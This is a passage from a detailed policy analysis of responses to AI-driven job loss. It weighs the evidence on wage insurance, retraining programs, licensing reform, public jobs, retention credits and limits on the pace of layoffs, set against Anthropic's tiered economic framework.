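Hyman and colleagues accept that their calculation does not cover a program large enough to change the behavior of the whole market. That limit matters if AI displaces accountants, paralegals and programmers all at once. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for the old program, so when one of them found a job quickly, other job seekers were barely affected. Employers also did not know which applicants had wage insurance. If most applicants had it, employers could offer lower pay. Displaced workers would also compete for the same openings. If 100 accountants apply for 20 jobs, a subsidy can change who gets them and how soon, but the other 80 still need benefits.

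Some of their results are more encouraging. The program worked in a poor labor market. National unemployment was between about 7% and 10% when the layoffs took place, and the effect was no weaker in counties with high unemployment. The researchers also found no significant difference by education. But only 17% of the certified workers had a college degree, and results from weak local economies may not hold if demand for one kind of skill collapses nationwide.

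Lower pay could also create some jobs. In the projections that Anthropic's economists published in September, unemployment rises partly because office workers' pay falls too slowly, and wage insurance would make lower pay easier to accept. It would therefore reduce unemployment by more than it would if workers were only competing for a fixed number of openings. But it would also cost more, because payments increase as pay falls. If displacement is widespread, a government should budget for wage insurance as a cost.

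Wage insurance may still be worth paying for. In Canada the government lost C$1,340 for each person offered the supplement, but those who received it got C$8,705 on average, and Voyer concluded that such a program could work well as compensation even if it did little to speed up the return to work. A more basic limit is that wage insurance helps only people who lose a job and find another. It gives nothing to someone whose pay falls in the same job, or to a graduate who was never hired and so has no old salary to insure.

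### Plans for a national program

Policymakers would first have to decide whether a national program should require proof that AI caused the job loss. TAA's investigators struggled to tell the effects of trade from those of automation, and rejected about 40% of applications over the program's life. Covering everyone who is laid off would avoid the need for this proof but cost more. Insuring a million workers like the one in the example would cost $10 billion with the $10,000 cap and $20 billion without it, before any savings.

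Private insurers are unlikely to offer wage insurance. Hyman and colleagues argue that people who expect to lose their jobs would be the most eager to buy it, which would make policies too expensive for everyone else.

The economist Robert Litan has proposed wage insurance in various forms since the 1980s. Many American proposals from that period resembled the TAA program in their subsidy rate, duration and cap, and some would have covered far more workers. Litan's 2026 Brookings article, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, presents a costed strategy for protecting workers from disruption by AI. Whether any such plan is affordable depends heavily on how many workers AI displaces at once and whether the savings in the TAA study would also apply to those workers.

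The think tank Third Way has also called for federal wage insurance for people who take lower-paid jobs because of AI, The Hill reported. Third Way expects disruption more than permanent job loss, the situation wage insurance suits best.

### Paying people to work when work is scarce

Anthropic is less consistent about the opposite situation. In the framework, it warns about entrenching the link between income and employment. It does not specify which measures this warning covers, but wage insurance is an obvious candidate, since only people with jobs can receive it. Yet in Tier 3 Anthropic wants to raise the caps on wage insurance and lengthen its duration.

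In the same passage, Anthropic argues that unemployment benefits should move toward a common floor in Tier 3, because it is hard to justify paying people according to their old salaries for years. A larger and longer wage insurance program would also conflict with this argument, since it would base payments on old salaries for years. With no cap, a lawyer whose pay fell from $200,000 to $60,000 would receive $70,000 a year in wage insurance, while a cashier who had always earned $30,000 and could not find work would get only basic-needs relief.

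Anthropic proposes basic-needs relief alongside wage insurance, so people without work would still get support. It could also reasonably argue that some jobs will remain in Tier 3, that many will pay less, and that people who want them deserve support. That is a reason to support low-paid work, but the payment needn't depend on what someone used to earn.

Another Canadian experiment, the Self-Sufficiency Project, paid people leaving welfare half the gap between their earnings and a fixed benchmark unrelated to their previous pay. Hyman and colleagues report that it increased employment and earnings by about as much as the American program and paid for itself. If Tier 3 used a benchmark of $50,000, a former lawyer and a former cashier who each took a job at $30,000 would both receive $10,000 a year. That would fit Anthropic's common floor much better, but it would still leave out everyone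 who could not find a job.

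## Moving displaced workers into new jobs

Wage insurance pays nothing to people who are still looking for work. For them, Anthropic proposes training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations, job-matching platforms, help for hard-hit industries and, in Tier 3, public jobs.

The grants would pay only for training for jobs that are in demand now. Anthropic prefers employer-linked programs to ordinary government retraining because some employer-linked programs have raised incomes substantially.

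### What ordinary retraining has achieved

In the late 1980s, researchers randomly decided which of about 20,000 applicants could join programs under the Job Training Partnership Act. Over the next 30 months, the adults who could join earned roughly 5–10% more than those who could not, but young people gained nothing.

A later trial tested training separately from the other help that job centers give. Between November 2011 and April 2013, the research firm Mathematica and its partners randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers to three levels of service under the Workforce Investment Act. One group could use only basic services, such as job listings. A second could also get intensive services, meaning one-to-one help such as career counseling. A third could get all of this and money for training. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (McConnell, Fortson and colleagues,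 2016) reported 15-month results, in which intensive services raised quarterly earnings by about $600, or 17%. The offer of training money added no detectable benefit within 30 months, so the gain came from the intensive services, which cost less than training.

Thirty months may be too short to judge training. *What Works?*, by Card, Kluve and Weber, combined the results of 207 studies. These cover programs in almost 50 countries, according to Weber's summary for the Finnish research institute VATT. On average, programs for the unemployed had almost no effect in the first year or so and a more positive effect after two or three years. The later gains were larger for programs that taught skills than for those that only helped with the job search.

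The current American system, under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014, trains very few people. In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) analyzed 23 million participation records from 2017 to 2023 and found that only about 5% involved any training. Among participants with usable records, 45% returned to their previous industry and 27% to their previous occupation.

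More than three-quarters of the people who trained earned more afterwards, but this is weaker evidence that training works than it seems. Before training, they had earned about half as much as other participants, and people often enter training after a period of unusually low earnings, so many would have recovered anyway. The figures also exclude everyone who did not find work. Most trainees did not move into less routine jobs, and the most common occupation after training was truck driving, at 16%, which would be at risk if self-driving trucks spread.

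Apprenticeships had the best results, although the people who get into them may be more employable to begin with. Only 2% of the training in 2023–24 was through apprenticeships. Most trainees use a voucher to choose from over 75,000 programs, without comparable figures on how well each one works. By one estimate that Jacobs and Canedy cite, about 40% of participants end up in low-wage support jobs such as nursing assistant.

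### Retraining people from jobs exposed to AI

The evidence on AI-exposed workers is more encouraging. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied the same federal training system, matching about 108,000 cases of training with similar people who had received only job search assistance. Trainees from exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches. The gain was about 29% smaller for those who aimed for another AI-intensive occupation than for those who trained for something more general.

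In a revised version of the study that adds data for 2024, Hyman and colleagues estimate that the gain from retraining for workers exposed to AI rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. They attribute the increase mainly to people moving into less exposed jobs, and to a lesser extent to training in skills that complement AI.

These estimates could easily be too high. Caseworkers decide who gets training and may choose the people with the best prospects, and matching can only partly correct for this. The 2025 version also includes only people with earnings in every quarter the researchers observed, so it cannot show whether training helps people find a job.

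The trainees also differ from the people in most forecasts of AI job loss. Their most common exposed occupations were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, according to an interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025). A cashier can gain a lot by becoming a licensed practical nurse, while a programmer may take a large pay cut.

### Why employer-linked programs did better

Sectoral programs train people for a specific group of jobs in one industry, usually for six months or less, and then help them find work. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomized evaluations covering eight such programs and almost 6,500 people, most of them on low incomes and without a degree. Earnings rose by 14–39% in the year after training. The three evaluations that followed people for five to eleven years still found gains of 12–34% at the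 end. Earlier training programs had rarely done this well, and their effects tended to fade.

WorkAdvance is the most useful of the four because it tested one model in four places. Between 2011 and 2013, four local organizations enrolled 2,564 people and randomly gave about half of them access to the program. *Long-Term Effects of a Sectoral Advancement Strategy* (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2020) reports both groups' earnings through 2018.

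| Provider | Jobs it trained for | Rise in share working in that field | Yearly earnings gain, years 2–3 | Earnings gain in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, New York | Information technology (IT) | 42 points | $4,877 | $6,281 |
| Madison Strategies, Tulsa | Transportation, manufacturing | 23 points | $870 | $787 |
| Towards Employment, Ohio | Health care, manufacturing | 18 points | $1,532 | $1,404 |
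| St. Nicks Alliance, New York | Environmental cleanup, pest control | 11 points | −$90 | $2,849 |

Only the Per Scholas earnings gains are statistically significant. Across all four providers, WorkAdvance participants earned $2,716 (about 11%) more in 2018 than the control group, but they were no more likely to have a job (79% against 80%). Anthropic's higher tiers have to address people being unable to find any work, and WorkAdvance is much weaker evidence that training would help with that than that it leads to better-paid work.

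The choice of target jobs seems to explain most of the difference between the providers. Per Scholas trained people for jobs such as network administrator, which paid about $63,000 on average. Pest control workers averaged $27,000, and the field St. Nicks trained people for paid about the same as the jobs they would have found anyway. Three later trials of health care programs found no detectable gains after three years. The programs had aimed at relatively low-paid jobs, and people in the control groups got almost as much training elsewhere.

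Staff at training programs with ties to employers learn which skills firms are short of, and they can vouch for applicants whom recruiters would otherwise overlook. Per Scholas taught computer repair and refurbishment in the early 2000s and a broader range of IT skills a decade later, and it raised participants' earnings both times. Employers tend to teach too few of the skills that are useful across an industry, because a rival can hire the worker after the training. Programs that end in a recognized certificate fill that gap.

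Placing workers in jobs without training them first seems less effective. Two of the WorkAdvance providers first tried to place half of their participants straight into jobs, but largely gave that up because the results were disappointing. Later groups, nearly all of whom trained first, did somewhat better, though the difference could be due to chance.

All the programs also screened applicants, for example with reading and math tests, interviews and drug tests. The results therefore apply only to people with enough motivation and basic skills to get in. The screening does not inflate the measured effect, because the researchers randomized only people who had already passed.

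### How long a program takes to pay for itself

Katz and colleagues report that Per Scholas cost $4,459 per person more than the services the control group used. Dividing that by the yearly earnings gain in years two and three gives the time it takes to break even:

$4,459 ÷ $4,877 a year ≈ 0.9 years

People earn less while they train, so the gains probably didn't exceed the cost until late in the second year after enrollment. St. Nicks cost $7,527 per person and had produced no gain by year three. At the four providers' average gain of $1,965 a year, a program would break even in 2.3 years at the Per Scholas cost and 3.8 years at the St. Nicks cost.

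This calculation counts gains to anyone, but a government gets back only the extra tax and the benefits it no longer has to pay. Schaberg and Greenberg estimate that Per Scholas still left public budgets $11,370 per person better off after about five years. Public budgets roughly broke even on the programs in Tulsa and Ohio. St. Nicks left them $4,130 per person worse off, and they come out ahead only if the later earnings gains last for ten years.

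Federal training vouchers cost roughly $2,500 each, based on Jacobs and Canedy's totals. Anthropic does not say how large its grants would be, but grants of that size would not cover a program like Per Scholas.

### Whether the success would survive expansion

A program that trains a few hundred people in a large city barely affects anyone else's chances of finding work. If it trained 20,000, many of them would compete for the same openings, which is also the problem with wage insurance on a large scale. A trial would still make the program look successful, because it compares the trainees with people who did not get in, some of whom miss out on jobs that go to the trainees.

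Bruno Crépon and colleagues measured this effect in France by varying the share of young job seekers in each area who received job search help. Much of the benefit came at the expense of other job seekers where unemployment was high, but this hardly happened where it was low. If half of a Per Scholas trainee's gain came at the expense of other workers, the program would need 1.8 years of gains to cover its cost instead of 0.9.

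This may also explain a disagreement about recessions. Card and colleagues found that programs were more likely to show positive effects in a recession, while Hyman and colleagues found the largest returns when workers were scarce. Most evaluations don't measure the effect on people whom trainees displace, so a program can look good in a recession partly because its participants get jobs that others would have gotten, which would be of little help to a government in Tier 2.

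Katz and colleagues are more optimistic about sectoral programs, since these train people for growing fields and teach skills that employers are short of. They also argue that people who miss out on a well-paid job are likely to have other good options. But the argument depends on some fields growing, and AI may shrink the fields where these programs did best. Per Scholas trained people for IT, and Year Up, the program with the largest gains, placed young adults in entry-level jobs in IT, business and finance. Employers have hired fewer young people for much of this work since 2022. The programs' target fields that are less exposed to AI, such as personal care, have mostly paid too little for training to produce a gain.

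Anthropic accepts much of this. It warns in the framework that retraining, job matching and mobility together may not restore full employment if AI becomes a general substitute for labor. *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests a "fire drill" in which a state rapidly expands selected programs to see whether they still work. The test would be informative only if it also followed job seekers who did not take part, as the French experiment did.

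### Licenses and job matching

Licensing rules can keep displaced workers out of new jobs even after they retrain. About 24% of American workers hold a license or a certification, and many of the jobs that AI seems less able to take over, such as nurse, electrician and teacher, require a license. Anthropic wants the federal government to pay states that recognize each other's licenses or make licenses quicker to get.

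Its main evidence is a 2023 study by Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas, who compared occupations that some states license more heavily than others. Licensing raised wages and hours for workers in an occupation but reduced the number of people employed in it. Customers valued the higher quality, but not enough to offset the higher prices. Kleiner and Soltas estimate the overall loss at about 12% of the value that workers and customers derive from an occupation. The estimate covers occupations whose licensing varies by state, so it provides little evidence about surgeons, whom every state licenses.

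Recognizing out-of-state licenses helps a nurse who moves from Ohio to Texas, but not a displaced paralegal who has never held a license. Only a shorter path to a license would help the paralegal, and that is harder to achieve because existing license holders benefit from the barrier and states would have to decide which requirements protect the public. Anthropic would not change the rules on what licensed workers may do and who supervises them. This avoids a dispute over safety, but it also means the reform would not let a nurse take on more of a doctor's work.

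Job-matching platforms are cheaper and reach more people. Anthropic has in mind AI systems that suggest jobs based on a person's skills, together with digital records of qualifications and work history that employers can check. It cites three experiments:

- In Scotland, Michèle Belot and colleagues invited job seekers to twelve weekly search sessions and showed half of them related occupations they might not have considered. These people looked at a wider range of jobs and got more interviews, especially if they had been searching narrowly.
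- In France, Luc Behaghel and colleagues randomly encouraged people in a pool of about 1.2 million job seekers to use a tool that pointed them to firms likely to hire. It raised the rate at which women found jobs by about 2%.
- In Sweden, Thomas Le Barbanchon and colleagues added personalized recommendations to the largest online job board. Employment over the next six months was 0.6% higher among the people who received them.

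Effects this small can still be worthwhile, since showing one more person a recommendation costs almost nothing. The Swedish team also found little sign that the people helped by the recommendations were crowding out others. But a platform can only match people with vacancies that exist. It may be most useful alongside training, where it could show people which of those 75,000 programs had led to jobs.

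### Help for workers in one industry

Anthropic's Tier 2 package for hard-hit industries could combine retraining and job search help with income support and relocation. Anthropic says that counseling and job search assistance have "modest positive effects on earnings", citing the Workforce Investment Act trial, but the 17% gain in that trial after 15 months was quite large for a service of this kind.

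The closest precedent for the whole package is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which also included the American wage insurance program. Many people considered TAA's training a failure, partly because trainees gave up earnings for a long time before they saw any benefit. More detailed data have since changed that assessment, and the Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* notes that recent research finds positive returns for workers in the program.

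Officials could assess TAA claims one workplace at a time, but AI affects occupations that are spread across the economy. A bookkeeper at a furniture maker and one at a hospital could lose their jobs to the same software, even if neither industry looks especially troubled. Basing eligibility on occupation would fit the problem better, but it would require the same kind of official list of occupations as the capital accounts for exposed workers.

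Relocation help has a similar weakness. It suits workers whose town has lost its main employer while other places are hiring. If AI reduces demand for office work everywhere, moving to another city will not help office workers much unless they also change occupation.

### Public jobs in teaching and care

If private employers do not create enough work, the government can pay for it directly. In Tier 3, Anthropic wants the government to spend part of any surplus from AI on "human- and community-facing work". It argues that some of the jobs most resistant to AI are ones the US has long struggled to fill. It cites a Government Accountability Office report on teacher shortages and federal projections of the health workforce up to 2038. It does not say how many workers these fields lack or how many jobs it would fund.

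Anthropic gives two reasons for the spending. It would close staffing gaps that present funding has not closed, and it would keep paid work available for people who want it. Anthropic acknowledges that the wish to preserve work rests on a value judgment, that work gives people something income alone does not. It says that not everyone shares this judgment and that its case for the spending does not depend on it.

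If schools lack teachers and care homes lack nurses, hiring them is worthwhile whatever one thinks about the dignity of work. It would be worthwhile at 4% unemployment too, though a slump makes it cheaper because the people hired would otherwise be idle and drawing benefits. But this justifies hiring only until the vacancies are filled, which could happen long before everyone out of work in Tier 3 had a job. If the government kept hiring once the extra services were worth less than they cost, the main remaining reason would be the value of work itself.

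If each job cost $60,000 a year, including benefits, a million jobs would cost $60 billion a year and 10 million would cost $600 billion, more than 8% of current federal spending. The net cost would be lower, since those workers would pay tax and need less support. But the $60,000 spent on one job could instead give three people a basic payment of $20,000 a year, so the services these workers provide would have to be worth a good deal to justify the difference.

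Low pay is one reason many of these jobs are vacant. Personal care aide was the most common job in the targeted fields among people who went through the Ohio program. Aides nationally earned about $13,000 a year on average in 2013–15, partly because many worked part-time. A government could offer more, but it could hardly pay newcomers more than existing workers. The US has about four million home health and personal care aides, so a raise of $10,000 each would cost about $40 billion a year before anyone new was hired.

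Better-paid care jobs take longer to train for. Project Quest, a program in San Antonio, supported people through one to three years of community college, mostly for health care jobs such as nursing. Participants earned less than the control group for the first two years and clearly more only from the fourth year, but they were still earning 15% more in the eleventh year. That is a good result for people who started on low incomes. A displaced office worker would need something to live on in the meantime. Anthropic's Tier 2 offers higher relief payments to people who enter shortage jobs, but this would help only if the payments were also paid during training.

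Little is known about whether office workers would want these jobs. Trainees who moved into health care under the federal system came mostly from low-earning groups, and many other participants returned to their old field. Some people would welcome the change, but schools and care homes also have to turn away applicants who are unsuited to the work, even those who badly need a job.

Anthropic is inviting researchers to run pilot programs that fund jobs in teaching, libraries, parks and community health, and others that guarantee jobs to displaced workers. It compares the guaranteed jobs to the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young men to plant trees and build trails during the Depression. Those recruits were mostly single and had few alternatives, so their willingness to join is a poor guide to whether a 50-year-old accountant with a mortgage would become a classroom aide at half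 the pay.

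## Slowing the pace of job losses

Retraining an office worker for a better-paid care job can take years, so it matters how many people need new work at once. Anthropic proposes two ways to slow the losses. In Tier 1, firms that adopt AI would get multi-year tax credits for moving workers into "substantially different roles" instead of laying them off. In Tier 2, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives that "manage the pace of displacement". These measures would have to cover every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors.

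Both measures concern how quickly employers replace people with AI. Neither would halt AI development, although Windfall Trust described the second as conditional support for slowing it. The confusion is understandable because Anthropic writes about the "rollout" of AI and wants uniform rules "across the field", which could mean all employers or only the companies that build AI.

### Why firms might automate too fast

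A firm that automates to save money usually makes the economy richer too, and in principle the winners could compensate the losers. The argument for slowing down starts from the fact that, in practice, displaced workers take a long time to find new jobs and cannot borrow much against future pay, and governments compensate them poorly.

Suppose automation costs a worker $90 of pay this year but adds $100 next year, because the economy has become more productive. At 5% interest, next year's $100 is worth about $95 today, so the change looks worthwhile. A worker who has run out of savings and can borrow only on a credit card at 25% would value that $100 at $80, less than the $90 lost. Firms plan their investments using something like the 5% rate and have no reason to consider the worker's 25% rate.

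Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, built this problem into a model of the US economy. Workers in the model can change occupation only occasionally, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and permanently lose some productivity when they move. The government can tax automation but cannot pay displaced workers enough to keep them from running short of cash. Under the best tax, automation takes 22 years to reach half its eventual level, instead of 16.

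In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) rely on fairness instead. An extra dollar matters more to someone whose pay has just fallen, so slowing automation can raise total well-being even if it reduces output somewhat. In their model, technology automates certain jobs and lowers their wages, and workers leave those jobs at a steady rate. A rate of only 2.7% a year matches what happened to Americans in routine jobs after 1985. At that rate, excluding those who had retired, about three-quarters of the workers would still be in the shrinking jobs after ten years.

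Lehr and Restrepo assume that the government cannot target help at workers hurt by automation, since a benefit for everyone on a low income also goes to people who earn little for other reasons. A tax on automation reaches the affected workers because it supports wages in their jobs.

| | Beraja and Zorzi | Lehr and Restrepo |
|---|---|---|
| Best tax on automation | About 5%, rising to 7% over a decade, roughly zero by year 25 | 7–16% at first, depending on how well workers can save and share risks, then phased out |
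| Effect of the tax on displaced workers | Gain of 0.80% | Gain of 2–4 points, which turns a loss of 1–3% into a small gain |
| Effect of the tax on other workers | Loss of 0.19% | Loss of 1–2 points, out of a gain of 8% from automation |

The effects are changes in well-being, expressed as the equivalent change in consumption. Beraja and Zorzi estimate a gain of 0.20% for society as a whole. In a 2022 working paper with the same title, they had estimated 4%, twenty times as much, so the direction of the result seems much more reliable than its size.

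Lehr and Restrepo also tested halving the speed at which the technology improves, with no tax, and found that welfare fell by 0.42%. A small tax mainly deters automation that would barely have saved money, and it raises revenue that the government can share out, whereas slower progress makes every use of the technology more expensive and raises no revenue. This is an argument for slowing the rollout of AI rather than its development, at least where jobs are concerned.

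Not every model supports slowing automation. In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, a policy that lowers taxes on capital raises workers' welfare by 0.7% and entrepreneurs' by 21.6%.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI. The two models in the table are based on the automation of routine jobs since the 1980s, which took decades, while wages in other occupations rose. A faster shock would cut incomes more sharply and strengthen the case for slowing automation. But slowing it would achieve less if AI left few growing occupations for workers to move into.

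*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026), which Anthropic cites in support of pacing, finds that guiding technology in workers' favor is worth more when the safety net is inefficient. According to the paper, the value of such guidance rises at first as technology makes labor less valuable, but past a certain point it falls and the government should rely more on redistribution. This broadly fits Anthropic's order of pacing in Tier 2 and new redistribution in Tier 3, although the turning point depends on the economic value of labor, which the unemployment rate measures poorly.

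### Paying firms to keep their workers

Anthropic cites Lehr and Restrepo and Beraja and Zorzi as evidence for its retention credits, but both papers mainly study taxes on automation. Unlike a tax, a retention credit goes only to firms that adopt AI, so it could speed up adoption while reducing layoffs. That may be an advantage, because Lehr and Restrepo point out that if a government could subsidize the wages of exactly the workers hurt by a technology, it would have no reason to slow the technology down. A retention credit resembles such a subsidy if it goes to people who would otherwise have lost their jobs.

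The main evidence on paying firms to keep staff comes from short-time work, in which a firm in difficulty cuts hours instead of jobs and the government replaces part of the lost pay. In *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (2023), Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied Italy's scheme by comparing firms that were eligible, based on their industry and size, with firms that were not. Firms that used the scheme cut hours sharply and kept many more employees than they otherwise would have. But less productive firms were more likely to join, and the benefit to workers largely disappeared when the subsidy ended. The scheme also kept people from moving to better firms.

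Giupponi and Landais see more value in short-time work when a shock is temporary. A job that AI has taken over will probably not come back, so paying a firm to keep someone in it would only postpone the loss. Anthropic's condition that workers move into different roles deals with part of this problem, but it does not stop a weak firm from using the credit to stay in business.

The Employee Retention Credit, a US pandemic tax break, shows how badly the administration of a job-retention subsidy can go wrong. It was worth up to $26,000 for each worker an employer kept on in 2020 and 2021. Promoters who took a share of the refund persuaded many ineligible businesses to apply. The Internal Revenue Service stopped processing new claims in September 2023. In June 2024, after reviewing about a million claims, it reported that 10–20% showed clear signs of error and another 60–70% carried an unacceptable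 risk of being wrong. Many firms also applied too late for the money to affect whom they kept.

The pandemic credit had fairly simple tests, such as a large fall in a firm's sales. Under Anthropic's proposal, officials would have to check that a firm had adopted AI and that a worker's new role was substantially different. A firm could change a customer service agent's title to "AI support specialist" while leaving the work much the same.

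Even honest claims can be expensive, because firms collect the credit for workers they would have kept anyway. Suppose the credit is $10,000 a year for three years and a firm moves 100 workers into new roles. It would have moved 80 of them without any help, so the credit saves 20 jobs:

100 workers × $30,000 ÷ 20 jobs saved = $150,000 per job saved

The result depends almost entirely on how many of the jobs were really at risk:

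| Share of credited jobs that would otherwise have gone | Cost per job saved |
|---|---|
| 100% | $30,000 |
| 50% | $60,000 |
| 20% | $150,000 |
| 10% | $300,000 |

The government would recover some of this. Based on the figures in Hyman and colleagues' wage insurance study, if each of the 20 workers earned $60,000 and would have been unemployed for six months, it would save about $16,000 per job in benefits and lost income tax. The credit would pay for itself only if it were worth no more than about $3,200 per worker in total. For $150,000, the government could instead give 15 people the maximum wage insurance payment under the old American rules.

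The high figures are realistic. David Autor and colleagues estimated that the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave small businesses forgivable loans during the pandemic, cost roughly $170,000 to $260,000 for each job it preserved for a year. Most of the money went to firms that would have kept their workers anyway, or to their owners and creditors.

A better design would pay only for workers kept above a baseline. If officials knew that the firm would have moved 80 people anyway, they could pay for only the other 20 and spend $30,000 per job. But they don't know this, and the firm has an incentive to exaggerate the layoffs it was planning. Officials could use the average for similar firms as the baseline, but that would reward firms that were doing well for other reasons.

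### Rules on the pace of layoffs

Anthropic does not say what its Tier 2 rules would contain. They could require longer notice of layoffs, limit the share of its staff that a firm may lay off in a year, or charge firms for each layoff. Any of these could reduce unemployment even if the same number of people eventually lost their jobs, because fewer would be searching at the same time:

People out of work = people displaced each year × average years needed to find a job

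If 10 million people lose their jobs over two years and each needs six months to find another, about 2.5 million are out of work at any time, or 1.5% of the labor force. If the losses are spread over five years, the figure is 1 million, or 0.6%. The difference would probably be larger in practice, since a search takes longer when more people are competing. But this holds only if there are jobs to find, and if there are not, slower layoffs only postpone the unemployment.

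The postponement can still be useful if workers know about it. Lehr and Restrepo find that when workers can save, the best policy holds automation back entirely for four or five years, much as if firms had to announce it that far ahead. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act requires far less notice, generally 60 days before a mass layoff at employers with 100 or more staff. Anthropic cites a government review of that law as a warning about noncompliance. Slowing automation also gives the workers it protects less reason to leave jobs that will disappear anyway. When Lehr and Restrepo allow for this, the best tax ends sooner.

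The biggest weakness of a rule limiting layoffs is that firms can shrink without laying anyone off. If a firm with 1,000 employees wants to cut 300 jobs and 100 people leave voluntarily each year, it can reach its target in three years by not replacing them, which eliminates 300 openings for job seekers. AI seems to have affected young people in much the same way so far, by reducing hiring. A limit on layoffs would not help them, and it could make firms even more reluctant to hire someone they might not be able to let go. Retention credits also favor people who already have jobs.

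Regulators could limit cuts in total headcount instead. That would cover hiring freezes, but it would also restrict firms that are shrinking because they have lost customers. And it would not affect a new company that uses AI from the start and never hires the kind of workers its older rivals must keep.

Someone would also have to decide which job losses count. An employer that cut 50 jobs after buying an AI system and losing a contract could blame the contract to escape a rule that covered only AI layoffs. Covering all large layoffs while unemployment is above the trigger would prevent this, but it would also slow ordinary restructuring.

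A rule that covers every American employer stops them from undercutting one another, but a fully automated call center abroad could still undercut them, which is the same problem Anthropic identifies for a single firm. Many exposed jobs are in hospitals, schools and local government, which face little foreign competition. But programming and customer support are among the most exposed work and among the easiest to buy from another country, so a national rule would be weakest in some of the fields where displacement is most likely.

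The last objection is that slowing job losses would also reduce output. In the middle scenario of Anthropic's September projections, AI raises yearly growth from 2.0% to 5.4%. If rules delayed that increase by a year, output would be about 3% lower, or roughly $1 trillion a year at today's level. A rule about layoffs would not block all of that growth, since firms could still use AI to produce more with the same staff.

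Still, if the government could collect a fifth of the $1 trillion in tax, it could pay $20,000 a year to each of 10 million displaced workers. The case for slowing layoffs therefore depends on the reasons for thinking that such payments won't reach people. It is stronger in a state that cannot process unemployment claims on time, though fixing the claims system may cost less.

### Brakes that states already use

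Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), published in June, treats this kind of measure as one of four responses to AI. It defines "brakes" as limits on the automation of labor that do not discourage firms from adopting AI in general, which is close to Anthropic's position. The other three are "steers" that influence employers' and workers' choices, "buffers" such as unemployment insurance, and "shifts" such as a shorter working week or public ownership of AI wealth. States had already passed or proposed several brakes and steers:

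| Measure | Status in June 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois laws | Passed in 2025 | Prohibit AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals |
| "Human-in-the-loop" laws in California and other states | Passed from 2024 | Require human judgment in sensitive decisions, such as those on health insurance benefits |
| Bills in New York, Maine, Texas, Connecticut and elsewhere | Pending | Would prohibit AI in place of workers such as teachers, media workers and commercial truck drivers |
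| Bills on automation impact assessments | Proposed in several states | Would make employers assess a new technology before it changes core job functions |
| New York bills | Introduced | Would tax companies that replace workers, or withhold subsidies from them |

Unlike Anthropic's pacing rules, most of these measures cover a particular occupation or decision, whatever the unemployment rate, and the motive is often the safety of patients, students or consumers. They are easier to enforce, because an inspector can tell whether a therapist is human more easily than whether AI caused a layoff. But they protect few of the office workers most exposed to AI. A ban on replacing workers in one occupation may also outlast the people it was meant to help, whereas both of the models above stop slowing job losses once workers have had time to move.

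Governments can also change taxes that encourage automation. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that American taxes favor capital over labor and so lead firms to automate more than is good for society. They estimate that replacing the tax system of the 2010s with the best mix of taxes on labor and capital would raise employment by about 4%. Beraja and Zorzi note that South Korea has reduced its tax credits for investment in automation. Such a reform is more attractive than either of Anthropic's proposals because it needs no test of why a worker lost a job, though it would not respond quickly to a sudden wave of job losses.

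### Steering AI toward helping workers

Governments and companies could try to develop more AI that makes people more useful, instead of slowing AI that replaces them. Anthropic asks firms to do more with the same number of staff, to decide in advance how they will use the time AI saves, and to redesign entry-level jobs around AI.

In an earlier version of *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) modeled a government that cannot redistribute money and can raise workers' incomes only by influencing which technologies firms use. The more such a government cares about workers, the fewer tasks it automates. They contrast navigation systems, which let people with little local knowledge work as drivers, with self-driving vehicles, which may replace drivers altogether. They also find that firms will choose technology that makes workers with bargaining power easier to replace,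 even when that technology is less efficient.

INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek's account of this research for general readers, suggests lower taxes on labor, public research funding that takes account of effects on jobs, and a role for workers in decisions about technology. Giving workers that role would be difficult in the US, where just under 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union. Brookings reports that workers in the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be union members.

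Technology that helps workers do their jobs can still reduce employment. If AI makes bookkeepers twice as productive and customers want only 50% more bookkeeping, firms need 25% fewer bookkeepers. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, sorts new technologies into five types: those that make labor more productive, make capital more productive, automate tasks, let novices do experts' work, or create new tasks. Only the last type, which also creates demand for new human expertise, is clearly good for workers.

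McCrory ran into this difficulty at a Harvard forum in September 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026), McCrory said his team wanted to find out whether Anthropic could "operationalize directed technical change", or deliberately develop AI that complements workers. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said. The economist Jason Furman asked whether a model that replaced his research assistant would count as augmentation or displacement. McCrory answered that it would be both, augmenting Furman's work and displacing the assistant.

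Anthropic could try to increase the share of conversations in which people work with Claude instead of delegating tasks to it, since the payroll research links only delegation to weaker hiring of young people. But Furman's collaboration with Claude would look like augmentation in those data, and the assistant would not appear in them at all. To know whether this approach had worked, Anthropic would need to track employment at the firms that use its models. It would also have limited control over the outcome, because more than 80% of its revenue comes from customers who connect their own software to its models, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate that Windfall Trust reports. Those customers decide whether to use the time they save to expand or to cut staff.

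## Extending unemployment insurance

Anthropic's priority in Tier 2 is to extend unemployment insurance (UI), which it considers the most direct support for displaced workers and the quickest to expand. Benefits would automatically last longer when unemployment is high, under the same rule in every state.

### Who receives benefits today

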